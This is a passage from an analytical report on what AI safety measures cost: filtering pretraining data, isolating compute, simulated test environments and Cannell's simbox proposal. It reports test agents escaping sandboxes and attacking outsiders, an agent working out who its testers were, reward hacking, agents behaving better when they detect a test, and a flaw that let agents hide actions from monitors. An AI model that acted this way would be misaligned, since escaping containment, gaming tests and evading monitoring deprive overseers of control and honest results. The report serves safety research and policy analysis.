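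Despite its filter, gpt-oss was not clearly behind other open-weight models after further training and with access to a browser. This roughly fits the results of *Deep Ignorance*, in which fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence. But gpt-oss differs from the other open-weight models in many ways besides its filter, so comparing them cannot show how dangerous it would have been without one.

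### Selling two versions

A developer might avoid most of the lost sales by giving scientists a different model. O'Brien suggests training one model on filtered data and releasing it to more than 99% of users. Biologists and others who had registered in advance would get a version trained further on the deleted text.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest this would be affordable. Most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could restore the deleted material without starting again. In the example with $10 billion in revenue, if the second version kept four-fifths of the customers who would have left, the yearly loss would fall from $50 million to $10 million. The developer would have to pay for the extra training, check who its customers were, and protect the more dangerous version from theft.

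Another method, GRAM, puts both versions in a single model by keeping dual-use knowledge in a module that the developer can switch on or off. In Anthropic's experiments with seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM matched data filtering every time, and the difference between having the module on and off widened as the models grew. If this holds for commercial models, a false positive would matter much less, because an approved customer could still use the knowledge. However, the developer would have to keep the module secret, so the technique fits a closed model better than one whose parameters anyone can download.

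Filtering's main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that developers of closed models could use this by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. This would be cheaper because it needs no second model, but in the experiment with paper summaries, the filtered models still did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

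### Text about AI misbehaviour

Filtering may be easier to justify for text on how AI systems deceive people or escape control, because few customers need a model that knows how researchers set traps for misbehaving AI. Wei argued against filtering but said he would not rule it out for papers on controlling AI or for subjects with little dual-use content. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text on AI deception and control, but they did not test this.

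The benefit of filtering is less certain than its cost. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work well only for knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, and not for propensities such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which need no particular facts. In other experiments, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise it.

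Text about AI could affect both what a model knows and how it is inclined to act. Removing a description of a monitoring system takes away information the model might use to evade it, while removing stories about treacherous machines is meant to change the model's inclinations. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AI changed those inclinations much more effectively than deleting text did, but it also reduced general capability more.

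### Why open-weight models are different

Most of the arguments against filtering assume that the developer has other ways to protect a model. Wei's classifiers work because Anthropic runs the model on its own machines and sees every request. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control, because users can switch off any classifier that comes with the model and keep their copies if the developer later withdraws it.

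This makes the same filter worth more. Suppose it prevents 60% of the serious accidents that other safeguards would miss, and each accident would cost the developer $1 billion. For a closed model whose other safeguards have lowered the probability of an accident to 1%, the filter saves an expected $6 million. For an open-weight model without those safeguards, where the probability is 10%, it saves an expected $60 million. If the filter costs $56 million, as in the earlier example, only the second developer would adopt it.

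Filtering costs a company less in direct sales if it gives its model away, though it may still lose users to a rival whose model is better at biology. A vaccine laboratory can restore some of the missing knowledge by training its copy of the model on its own papers. An attacker with the same papers could do so too, so this gives legitimate users an advantage only to the extent that they have better data.

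Having to retrain can be a bigger problem with an open-weight model. A company that finds a gap in the filter of a closed model can restrict access while it trains a replacement. If an open-weight model is already on thousands of other people's computers, releasing a corrected version doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge from those copies. The developer therefore has more reason to pay for careful checks before release and to accept a filter that deletes too much. It may still underinvest, because the $1 billion in the example is generous and most of the harm from a downloaded model is likely to fall on others.

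## What it costs to isolate compute

Isolation costs money for as long as the isolated machines are in use, whereas a developer pays for most of a training data filter before training starts. The software that confines a model is often free. The larger costs come from the staff who run the isolated system, the researchers who work more slowly inside it, and the expensive processors that sit idle while someone fixes a problem.

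### Degrees of isolation

Engineers have four main ways to isolate a running program, and they often combine them.

| Degree of isolation | What the developer buys or builds | What becomes slower |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Set-up time | Very little |
| Virtual machine | Extra memory and processing power | Starting each test |
| Restricted network | A gateway, local copies of software, monitoring | Installing anything that is not on the allowlist |
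| Air gap | Dedicated machines, a secure site, staff on the spot | Almost everything that staff used to do remotely |

A container limits the files and connections that a program can access. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. In March, AISI (2026) released SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can break out of containers.

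**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, which puts a stronger barrier between the program and the real machine than a container does. It also uses more memory and takes longer to start. A ten-second startup would be negligible in a two-hour evaluation, but in reinforcement learning a model may make millions of short attempts. If each attempt lasts a minute and needs a fresh machine, the ten seconds add 17% to the running time, unless engineers start the next machine in advance.

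Containers and virtual machines do not necessarily keep a program off the internet. In the test that went wrong in July 2026, AISI used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, but AISI had allowed internet access, so the agents could act against outsiders without escaping.

An allowlist on a **restricted network** closes most of these routes, but someone has to decide what goes on it and check that each permitted service is safe. The flaw behind OpenAI's July escape was in an internal service that the test models used to install software. Gold reports in *What went wrong* (CNN) that neither OpenAI nor the software's supplier knew about it. Anyone who restricts a network therefore also has to pay for a search for unknown weaknesses in every service that stays connected.

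An air gap requires dedicated machines, separate even from the company's other systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cyber security at the consultancy Accenture, said air gaps were no longer really optional for such tests (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Accenture sells security services. None of the experts in the article gives a price for an air gap.

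A developer can also rent isolated compute. World Wide Technology, an American technology company, told Alspach that it had invested heavily over many years in a centre where customers can test AI models away from live systems. Some cloud companies sell disconnected regions, data centres cut off from the public internet. The developer pays a fee instead of making a large initial investment, but has to trust another company with a model that may be unreleased.

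#### Encrypted computing

Encrypted computing on GPUs, the processors that perform most AI computation, protects a model from the people who operate the machine it runs on. This method, also called confidential computing, is useful to a developer that rents processors and worries about theft, but it does not stop a model from using a network connection.

The encryption mainly slows the movement of data into and out of the GPU, while calculations inside the GPU run at close to normal speed. If a job spends a share *f* of its time moving data, and encryption makes those transfers take *k* times as long, then

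extra running time = *f* × (*k* − 1).

If transfers take three times as long, a job that spends 1% of its time on them takes 2% longer, and one that spends 10% takes 20% longer. A developer therefore has to measure the overhead on its own jobs, because a figure from a different kind of job could be badly wrong.

### Costs that do not appear on an invoice

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that companies should isolate their test models more aggressively. She said this might mean "flying engineers out to a data center" to plug into the network there, instead of working through the cloud as they are used to.

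Sending an engineer to repair isolated processors would cost more in idle hardware than in flights. Suppose a job on 1,000 processors fails, and each processor costs its owner $2.40 an hour even when idle. If an engineer can log in remotely and fix the fault in an hour, the idle processors cost $2,400. If the engineer has to travel and the repair takes a full day, they cost $57,600. A developer can avoid some of this by keeping engineers at the site, but must then persuade skilled people to work there.

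Isolated processors also tend to be idle between jobs. On an ordinary cluster, a product team can use whatever the safety team does not need. On an isolated one, staff would first have to move the work across the gap and check everything that came back out. The cost of a useful hour is

cost per hour of ownership ÷ share of time in use.

A cluster that costs $2.40 an hour and is busy 80% of the time costs $3 per useful hour. If it is busy only 50% of the time, each useful hour costs $4.80, or 60% more for the same calculations.

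Thorough tests add to the cost of isolating compute because they occupy the isolated machines for longer. AISI has found that agents do better when testers let them use more compute, so a test that stops early can underestimate what a model can do. AISI has also published a tool, optstop, that ends a test once its results are precise enough.

Programmers routinely use code packages that their computers download from public collections. On an isolated network, someone has to keep local copies, and a researcher who needs a missing package has to request it and wait for a colleague to check it. Security updates arrive late for the same reason, which can leave known flaws unfixed in the system meant to contain the model.

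Isolation can make a test less realistic. The agents in the AISI test used the internet partly to download tools. A model without such tools may fail a task that it could complete in the real world, and the tester would then underestimate the danger. The developer can avoid this by paying for copies of the websites and services that the model needs.

An isolated model can still learn a good deal about where it is. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform had, despite precautions, identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so researchers who want natural behaviour have to spend time removing such clues.

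Isolation also depends on who holds the model. An outside group testing a closed model usually connects to it on the developer's servers, so the group can isolate the agent's tools and workspace but cannot air-gap the model itself. Full isolation is available only to the developer, anyone the developer trusts with a copy, and people who study open-weight models.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for the security of AI developers comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Its five levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attackers a developer could resist. SL1 is enough only against amateurs, SL3 is meant to resist cybercrime gangs or malicious insiders, and SL5 is for a company that state hackers have made a priority target, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

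The scale's security levels measure how well a developer protects its weights, the parameters a model has learned, from theft. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack them. Containment has a different purpose, which is to keep a model from getting out. A developer could protect its weights well and still give a test agent an open internet connection, as AISI did.

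Preventing theft of the weights and containing a model require some of the same equipment, however. A thief who copies the weights and a model that tries to copy itself both have to move a very large file out of the data centre, so a restricted network would hinder both. This overlap affects a developer's incentives because the company itself bears the loss from stolen weights, while much of the harm from an escaped agent falls on others. A company that tightens its network to protect its weights gets some containment at no extra cost.

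This commercial motive is limited because much of a developer's advantage lies in its methods, which are spread across code, documents and employees' knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this know-how, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Isolated machines would therefore protect a company's methods less well than its weights.

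SL5, the highest security level, depends on specially built facilities and hardware that a developer has to plan years ahead, so it may have to spend money before it knows whether it will need them. If designing a new data centre so that it can later meet SL5 added $20 million to its cost, and rebuilding an ordinary one cost $200 million, the early spending would pay off if the chance of needing SL5 were more than 10%. A company that expects rivals to overtake it in the meantime may still prefer to wait. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach this level in the United States.

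### The UK AI Security Institute's pause

AISI has no customers and no commercial rivals, so its experience helps to separate the cost of isolation from the effects of competition.

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's Security Team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI later found that the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so its general security monitoring had taken up to three days to catch it. A monitor built for the evaluation might have blocked the behaviour at once.

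The delay was 65 days from 28 July to 1 October, when AISI announced that most evaluations could resume. AISI describes the work done by then as a first phase, so some of the delay continued after that date. Several AISI teams took part in the work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security agency.

AISI changed three things before it resumed:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access in each case. AISI planned network controls for its simulated networks that would limit what agents could reach while keeping the tests realistic.
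- **Monitoring.** A new system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Evaluation design.** Designers have to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it did not.

All three have ongoing costs as well as the one-time cost of rebuilding. Someone has to write and review each justification, respond to the monitor's alerts, and test each task before giving it to an agent. Under voluntary US guidance, operators should also confirm that their monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown controls work before restarting agents after any incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

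#### What the delay cost

AISI probably lost less than nine weeks of testing, because the pause covered only the most dangerous cyber evaluations. Other work continued, and on 28 September, for example, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks. If the paused tests made up a fifth of AISI's work, AISI lost the equivalent of a little under two weeks of its total work.

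AISI might also have had fewer new models to test. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American officials judged them secure, and later reversed this policy so that AISI could test models before release. If the restriction overlapped with the pause, the pause held up less testing.

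The incident report doesn't give the cost of the rebuilding. If ten people had worked on it full-time for nine weeks at $4,000 a week each, the labour would have cost $360,000. A company would probably have paid more for the same work, since AISI offers lower salaries than the private sector, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

AISI also had to review all 122 runs, audit earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, contact the people affected, and plan an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Better isolation would have avoided most of this work.

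#### Why AISI had not isolated the tests sooner

Justin Cappos, a cyber security professor at New York University, told Gold that AI companies have a strong incentive to leave out security controls unless their competitors have them too. AISI had no such competitors but also left out a precaution, even though it had most of the necessary skills from using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

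This fits the view that developers often neglect precautions they could afford. AISI's engineering team had used AI models to search its research platform for configuration errors, and AISI published an account of the exercise three weeks before the incident. More checking of this kind might not have helped, because the internet access was a deliberate choice and a search for errors would not necessarily flag it.

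AISI does face some pressure to work quickly. It tries to test models before their release, and its findings are less useful afterwards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand access and depends on the goodwill of developers, who may not want to wait for a slow evaluator. The case therefore shows that an organisation can miss a precaution without commercial competition, but it doesn't rule out pressure to save time.

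### Two budgets

Two hypothetical organisations show how these costs change with size. Both already use containers and virtual machines and now want a restricted network for a year of safety research.

The figures in this comparison are assumptions, chosen to make it easy to follow. The small group has five researchers, who cost $200,000 each a year, and rents 40,000 processor-hours at $3 each, for a total research budget of $1.12 million. The large developer has 200 researchers, who cost $400,000 each, and uses 30 million processor-hours at the same price, for a total of $170 million. Isolation raises the cost of both computing and researchers by 5% for the same output.

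| First-year cost of a restricted network | Small group | Large developer | Grows with the amount of research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and building it | $33,000 | $1 million | No |
| Gateway, software copies, log storage | $10,000 | $0.5 million | A little |
| Monitoring and upkeep | $50,000 | $2 million | A little |
| Slower computing | $6,000 | $4.5 million | Yes |
| Researchers' lost time | $50,000 | $4 million | Yes |
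| **Total** | **$149,000** | **$12 million** | |
| Share of research budget | 13% | 7% | |

The first three costs are mostly fixed. They take 8% of the small group's budget but 2% of the large developer's, even though its system is much more elaborate. Preparation can take far longer than the test. The work on AISI's Zero Energy range took five months, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved the range in just over five hours, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

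The small group's disadvantage is clearest in monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least four full-time employees, or five to cover holidays. The large developer budgets $2 million for this. The same coverage would cost the small group $1 million, as much as all its researchers. In the table, the group instead has a quarter of one engineer's time, so it must either run risky tests only while somebody is at work or rely on an automatic shutdown.

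Free software can reduce the cost of building the system. AISI released a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 and parts of its wider research software in June 2026. If these tools halved the two months of engineering in the small group's budget, the group would save about $17,000. It would still have to pay for monitoring and for its researchers' lost time.

#### Adding an air gap

An air gap changes the comparison because it raises the cost of processor time, on which the large developer spends a much greater share of its budget. If its isolated cluster is in use 50% of the time and its ordinary one 80%, each useful hour costs $4.80 instead of $3, which adds $54 million over 30 million hours. Ten more engineers at the site would add $4 million, and 1,000 trips at $2,000 each another $2 million. The air gap would then cost an extra $60 million in total, or 35% of the research budget.

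With these figures, renting a disconnected cloud region by the hour would save the developer money on processors if the provider charged less than 60% above the ordinary price.

The small group could buy a machine with eight processors and put it in the next room. At $2.40 per processor-hour, owning it would cost about $168,000 a year, compared with $120,000 for renting. The extra $48,000 is only 4% of the group's budget, and staff would not have to fly to another site. However, the group would need the money to buy the machine up front, and it could study only open-weight models small enough to run on it.

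Whether the large developer builds an air gap depends on how much risk remains once it has the restricted network. Suppose the probability of a serious accident is still 3% a year, and an accident would cost the firm $1 billion and other people $3 billion, as in the earlier example. A perfect air gap would save the firm $30 million a year in expected losses, half of what it would cost. The firm would therefore decline, even though the expected savings for everyone together would be $120 million, twice the cost.

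The firm might still air-gap only its most dangerous tests. If these use a tenth of the processor-hours, the idle time costs $5.4 million and the trips $0.2 million. The ten engineers still cost $4 million, because the site needs them however little it is used, which brings the total to $9.6 million. If those tests account for two of the three percentage points of risk, the firm avoids $20 million in expected losses, more than the air gap costs. But it has to know in advance which tests are the most dangerous, and AISI's experience shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated.

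## What it costs to build simulated environments

An agent being trained on an isolated machine to book flights needs imitations of a booking site, a payment service and an email account. It may also need simulated people to answer its messages.

Developers would want many of these copies even if they didn't plan to isolate anything. In reinforcement learning, hundreds of agents may attempt the same task from the same starting point. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the limits of current training, points out that a thousand agents cannot practise the same checkout on Amazon's real site, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Engineers can reset a copy of the site after each attempt.

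### What a developer pays for

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use training environments. They distinguish the environment, which is the software an agent acts on, from the tasks a developer sets in it. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the attempt. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task.

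| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | From $300,000 to more than $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Compute for training on one task | $2,400 |

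The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter. The compute figure is an estimate from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). The other prices come from the interviews, and only one interviewee gave the price for a copy of Slack.

**Compute.** Erdil and his co-authors assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that an attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a developer reuses the task in five training runs. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which is what customers then paid for Grok 4, a model from the company xAI:

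500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400.

The price customers pay is a fair measure only if the developer could have sold that computing to someone else. The figure of 500,000 tokens was also a forecast for the following year. At the 100,000 tokens the three had seen in practice, the total would be $480. Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and they conclude that developers should spend much more on each one because a poor task wastes the compute used to train on it.

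Much of the money pays for expert labour. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer that the data company Turing created. Its imaginary employees have salaries, performance reviews and office gossip. Another simulation contains a wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 invented documents. Suppliers hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to write such cases.

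Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, it might look up the solution online or read a later version of the code where the bug is already fixed. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup, but it doesn't help if the developer has left the answer in the agent's files. One founder said a grader needs many rounds of checking before it resists reward hacking.

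If a model fails every attempt at a task, its developer can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible until a person has solved it without seeing the answer. These human baselines are expensive for long tasks. If a task takes a skilled person 16 hours, and three people try it at $100 an hour each, the baseline costs $4,800, more than twice the usual top price for the task itself. A suite of 100 such tasks would need $480,000 of human work before any model attempted it.

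The website copies lose value as models improve, although SemiAnalysis describes them as a one-time purchase. A model learns only from tasks it sometimes completes and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. The developer then has to buy harder tasks, even if the copied website still works.

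### A training budget and a test budget

According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, agent benchmarks typically have between a few dozen and a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one.

In the following example, the training programme uses 50 simple websites, five complex products and 5,000 tasks at $1,000 each, while the safety test uses ten simple websites, one complex product and 200 tasks at $2,000 each. Two people spend eight hours on each test task at $100 an hour, and the model attempts each task 20 times at $7.50 an attempt. The quantities are assumed, but the prices of copies, tasks and compute follow the reported figures.

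| | Training | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of simple websites | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Copies of complex products | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Tasks and graders | $5 million | $400,000 |
| Human baselines | None | $320,000 |
| Compute | $12 million | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$19.5 million** | **$1.25 million** |

Compute accounts for more than 60% of the training budget but only 2% of the test budget. Cheaper processors would therefore save a safety team little money, because its main expenses are software and experts' time.

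A cyber range depends even more on expert labour. If six experts had spent the full five months on AISI's Zero Energy, at $15,000 a month each, their work would have cost $450,000. At that price, a range used to test only three models before it became too easy would cost $150,000 per model, although its builders could reuse parts of it in the next range.

### Does training demand pay for safety tests?

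Developers' total spending is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and forecasts that laboratories' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $50 million would bring spending to only $250 million. The two figures may cover different things, and the larger one is an amount Anthropic had discussed, not money it had spent.

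The investment firm Wing VC stands to gain if this market grows. It was among the investors that put $40 million into Bespoke Labs, a start-up that builds environments for training and testing agents (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

Some of this spending makes safety tests cheaper. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies selling environments and says OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. In the example above, borrowing the copies would save the safety team $500,000, or 40% of its budget. Training on copies rather than live websites also provides some containment at no extra cost.

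But the safety team would still need its own tasks. The grader for a shopping task checks whether the agent ordered the right item. A safety test might check whether the agent gave the customer's card number to a fraudulent seller while shopping, which requires a fraudulent seller and a different grader. There is little sign that customers request many such tests. An employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Benchmarks would then make up 5% to 9% of requests, and many of those presumably measure skill rather than safety.

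An environment's commercial value comes from the skill it teaches. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the gains between successive releases built on the same base model entirely to post-training, the stage that uses these environments. So most of the money goes toward making agents more capable, and the savings for safety teams are a by-product. If more capable agents are also harder to make safe, a possibility that Jensen and colleagues include in their model of competing firms, the extra capability could offset some of those savings.

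Suppliers also sell to a developer's rivals. ChinaTalk reports that American data companies sell about $500 million worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including training environments. A developer that wants an advantage from a new environment may therefore have to pay for exclusive rights.

An outside evaluator has its own reason to want exclusive rights, because it learns little from testing a model on tasks the model has already trained on. At four to five times the ordinary price, exclusive rights to the $400,000 of tasks in the example would cost $1.6 million to $2 million. The premium is more than twice what the team saved by borrowing websites. The team can avoid the premium by writing the tasks itself, if it has people with the right expertise.

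### The price of realism

A faithful copy of a complex product costs about 15 times as much as a simple website. Cheap copies are often too poor to use. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many environments are useless because people generate buggy websites with AI tools.

Simulated people add a cost to every run. Suppose an agent's task involves three colleagues, each played by a language model that uses as many tokens as the agent. The compute cost of one attempt rises from $7.50 to $30, and the 4,000 attempts in the example cost $120,000 instead of $30,000. A test without colleagues is cheaper, but it can't show whether the agent would deceive them.

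Poor realism also matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose an agent would misuse a password in 1% of real jobs, but it detects the test in 80% of simulated runs and never misuses the password in those. Testers would then see misuse in only 0.2% of runs, and they would need about 1,500 runs instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

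At $7.50 each, the extra runs cost only about $9,000. The bigger problem is that testers who don't know how often the agent recognises the simulation will report a misuse rate five times too low, and more runs will only make them more confident in it. They can improve the simulation or try to measure recognition directly, for instance by examining the agent's reasoning, but the agent may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

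Making a simulation more convincing can weaken its containment. Current news, real prices and functioning external services require either a live connection or regular imports of outside data. A more detailed simulation also gives the agent more information about the outside world, which it could use if it tries to escape.

### Cannell's simbox

An older proposal would limit what agents know from the start, to keep them from escaping a simulation or recognizing that they are in one. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) suggested raising agents inside a "simbox" (simulation sandbox), a firewalled virtual world whose inhabitants never learn that another world exists. Cannell wanted to discover which AGI designs produce agents that help others, while avoiding "an excessive alignment tax".

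The agents would learn only from their simulated world, which would have no computers, so they would lack the concepts needed to suspect a simulation. Magic would replace technology, so researchers could see how well agents invent things and what they do with dangerous powers. Human judges would score the agents' behaviour and keep the scores out of the simulation. In one possible final test, the agent that wins a struggle for power must either give up its own life to revive all the others or rule to their detriment.

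Cannell thought an agent somewhat more intelligent than people would be hard to contain if it had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation. That knowledge would also spoil the test. Religious belief could spoil it too, because an agent that expects a god to reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind. Designers would therefore have to invent belief systems for the simulated world in which no god judges how agents treat one another.

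#### His hardware estimates

Cannell expected early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs, with memory as the main limit. He estimated that a model the size of a human brain would need about 10 terabytes, plus 10 to 100 gigabytes for the current state of each agent.

A cluster of 1,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each has 80 terabytes of memory. If each agent needed its own 10-terabyte model and another 100 gigabytes, the cluster could hold only seven agents. If all the agents shared one model, the remaining 70 terabytes would be enough for 700. This agrees with Cannell's estimate that 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or faster if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. Sharing makes the agents less varied, so he proposed spreading near-identical agents across parallel copies of the simulated world.

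He estimated that the whole method would ideally add the cost of one training run. A developer that needs *N* runs to perfect a design would do them all inside simboxes, then train the approved design once more in the real world. With 20 runs of equal size, the alignment tax would be 5%.

However, the runs may not all cost the same. Suppose a developer has a budget of $200 million and spends half of it on small trials and half on one full-sized run. If it does the full-sized run in a simbox and then has to repeat it outside, it pays another $100 million, a tax of 50%. The low estimate also assumes that models learn nearly as well from the simulated world as from the internet.

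#### Too little compute

McCluskey (2022), in *Blog post review*, saw promise in simboxes (simulated environments) but expected them to fail by default, either because the cost of compute would make them uncompetitive or because developers would release AGI without enough testing. He was fairly confident that researchers could keep an agent inside if that were their top priority, but moderately worried if they had to balance it against other goals.

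His biggest concern was that a simbox would not get enough compute for a realistic world. A small village might reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but testers would need a larger society to learn how an agent treats outsiders. An agent that sees few resources may also be less ambitious than it would be in reality, but if the world seems to offer vast resources, it may try to use more than the simulation can support.

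Cannell proposed calculating only what an agent is observing, as video games do, so that the computing required depends on the number of observers and hardly at all on the size of the world. This works well for landscapes, but it saves less on the other inhabitants. Simple characters can fill a crowd with little computing, but a test of how an agent treats other minds needs some characters that can argue, bargain and hold a grudge, and each of those needs its own memory and computing.

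McCluskey also doubted that a world built from scratch could compete as a training environment. Researchers who didn't use simboxes were finding and creating learning environments that evolution never had, and he saw no reason to expect simboxes to keep up. One reader of the review made the more basic objection that the test needs humanlike agents for its subject to interact with, and nobody knew how to make them without copying human minds. Language models have weakened this objection because they can imitate people convincingly enough for many text-based tests.

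#### Tests unlike the real world

In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes strongly supported simbox testing and wanted researchers to start building the software for it immediately. But he pointed out that keeping an agent ignorant makes it easy to contain and also makes the test unlike reality. A design that produces kind agents in a world without computers may not produce kind agents in a world that has them.

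Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are about as well aligned as people born 2,000 years earlier, despite knowing far more. This is only partly reassuring, because modern knowledge hasn't let anyone copy their mind onto another machine, whereas an AGI that learns it is software might be able to do that. A test in a magical kingdom would have to include a good substitute for that discovery.

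Byrnes would treat the simbox as an extra layer of protection for a design that researchers already have theoretical reasons to trust. Theory could also make testing cheaper. Testers who have a theory of how a design might fail can work out which situations to build and leave the rest of the world crude, instead of paying for realism everywhere because they don't know which details matter. In 2022, Byrnes thought theory was not yet good enough for simboxes to cover every remaining way a design could fail.

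### What later practice has borne out

Cannell correctly predicted that developers would rely heavily on simulation. He also predicted that running a simulated world would cost little compared with running the AI inside it, and spending on environments is still small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, many times the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments.

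The labour of building simulated worlds has proved more expensive. Writing a task costs $200 to $2,000, which is significant next to the $480 to $2,400 of compute that a developer may use to train on it. Cannell did expect detailed world design to be much of the challenge. Suppliers now say their main difficulty is maintaining quality as they produce more tasks.

His plan to keep agents ignorant has fared worse. He doubted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would lead to AGI in its existing form, and expected developers to raise brain-like agents in virtual worlds. Developers have instead trained transformers on enormous amounts of web text, then taught them to act in copies of Slack and Excel. Their training therefore covers what a sandbox is before they are placed in one. The agent that identified AISI from inside a test had the background knowledge to interpret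 the clues it found.

Commercial incentives help explain the difference. Customers want agents that can use modern software, so training agents in a low-tech simulation would leave out much of what customers pay for. The developer could add knowledge of modern software in the final training run, but it would then be selling an agent that knew far more than the one it had tested.

Filtering text about AI from pretraining data is a cheaper way to withhold a little of the knowledge that helps an agent recognize a test. But an agent that has never read about safety tests may still notice that a supposedly busy online shop has no other customers.

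## What developers do when a safety measure costs them time or customers

Most of the public record of what developers do when safety measures slow them down or lose them customers comes from their own system cards (safety reports that accompany new models), safety policies and accounts of accidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain attacks their models had made on real organisations during tests.

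### What the companies say they do

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Every entry outside the last row is a company's claim about itself. The outside checks come from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Removed hazardous biosecurity text for its open-weight gpt-oss models. For Astra, reports filtering "including to reduce personal information" | Has tested filters for weapons-related text but does not rely on them |
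| Isolating risky tests and training | No live internet in frontier training, and stricter isolation for work on Astra | No internet by default in cyber evaluations, with a check before each one |
| Simulated environments | A cached copy of the web for training | Tests in which a second model invents the results of the agent's actions |
| Outside checks | METR and Redwood found weaknesses and had not verified the repairs | METR has agreed to investigate four incidents |

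The Astra card's training data section gives personal information as its only example of what OpenAI filters out. OpenAI was more specific about what it filtered for gpt-oss, which fits the earlier point that filtering is more valuable for open-weight models.

The companies' claims about isolation describe what they intend, and the isolation has sometimes failed. Anthropic's models reached the internet from cyber evaluations that were already supposed to be offline. Meta has also reported agents getting out of sandboxes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

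Outside reviewers can find problems that a company's own account omits. METR and Redwood found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards.

### Promises that depend on rivals

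Some safety policies specify when a company may relax them because of what its competitors do.

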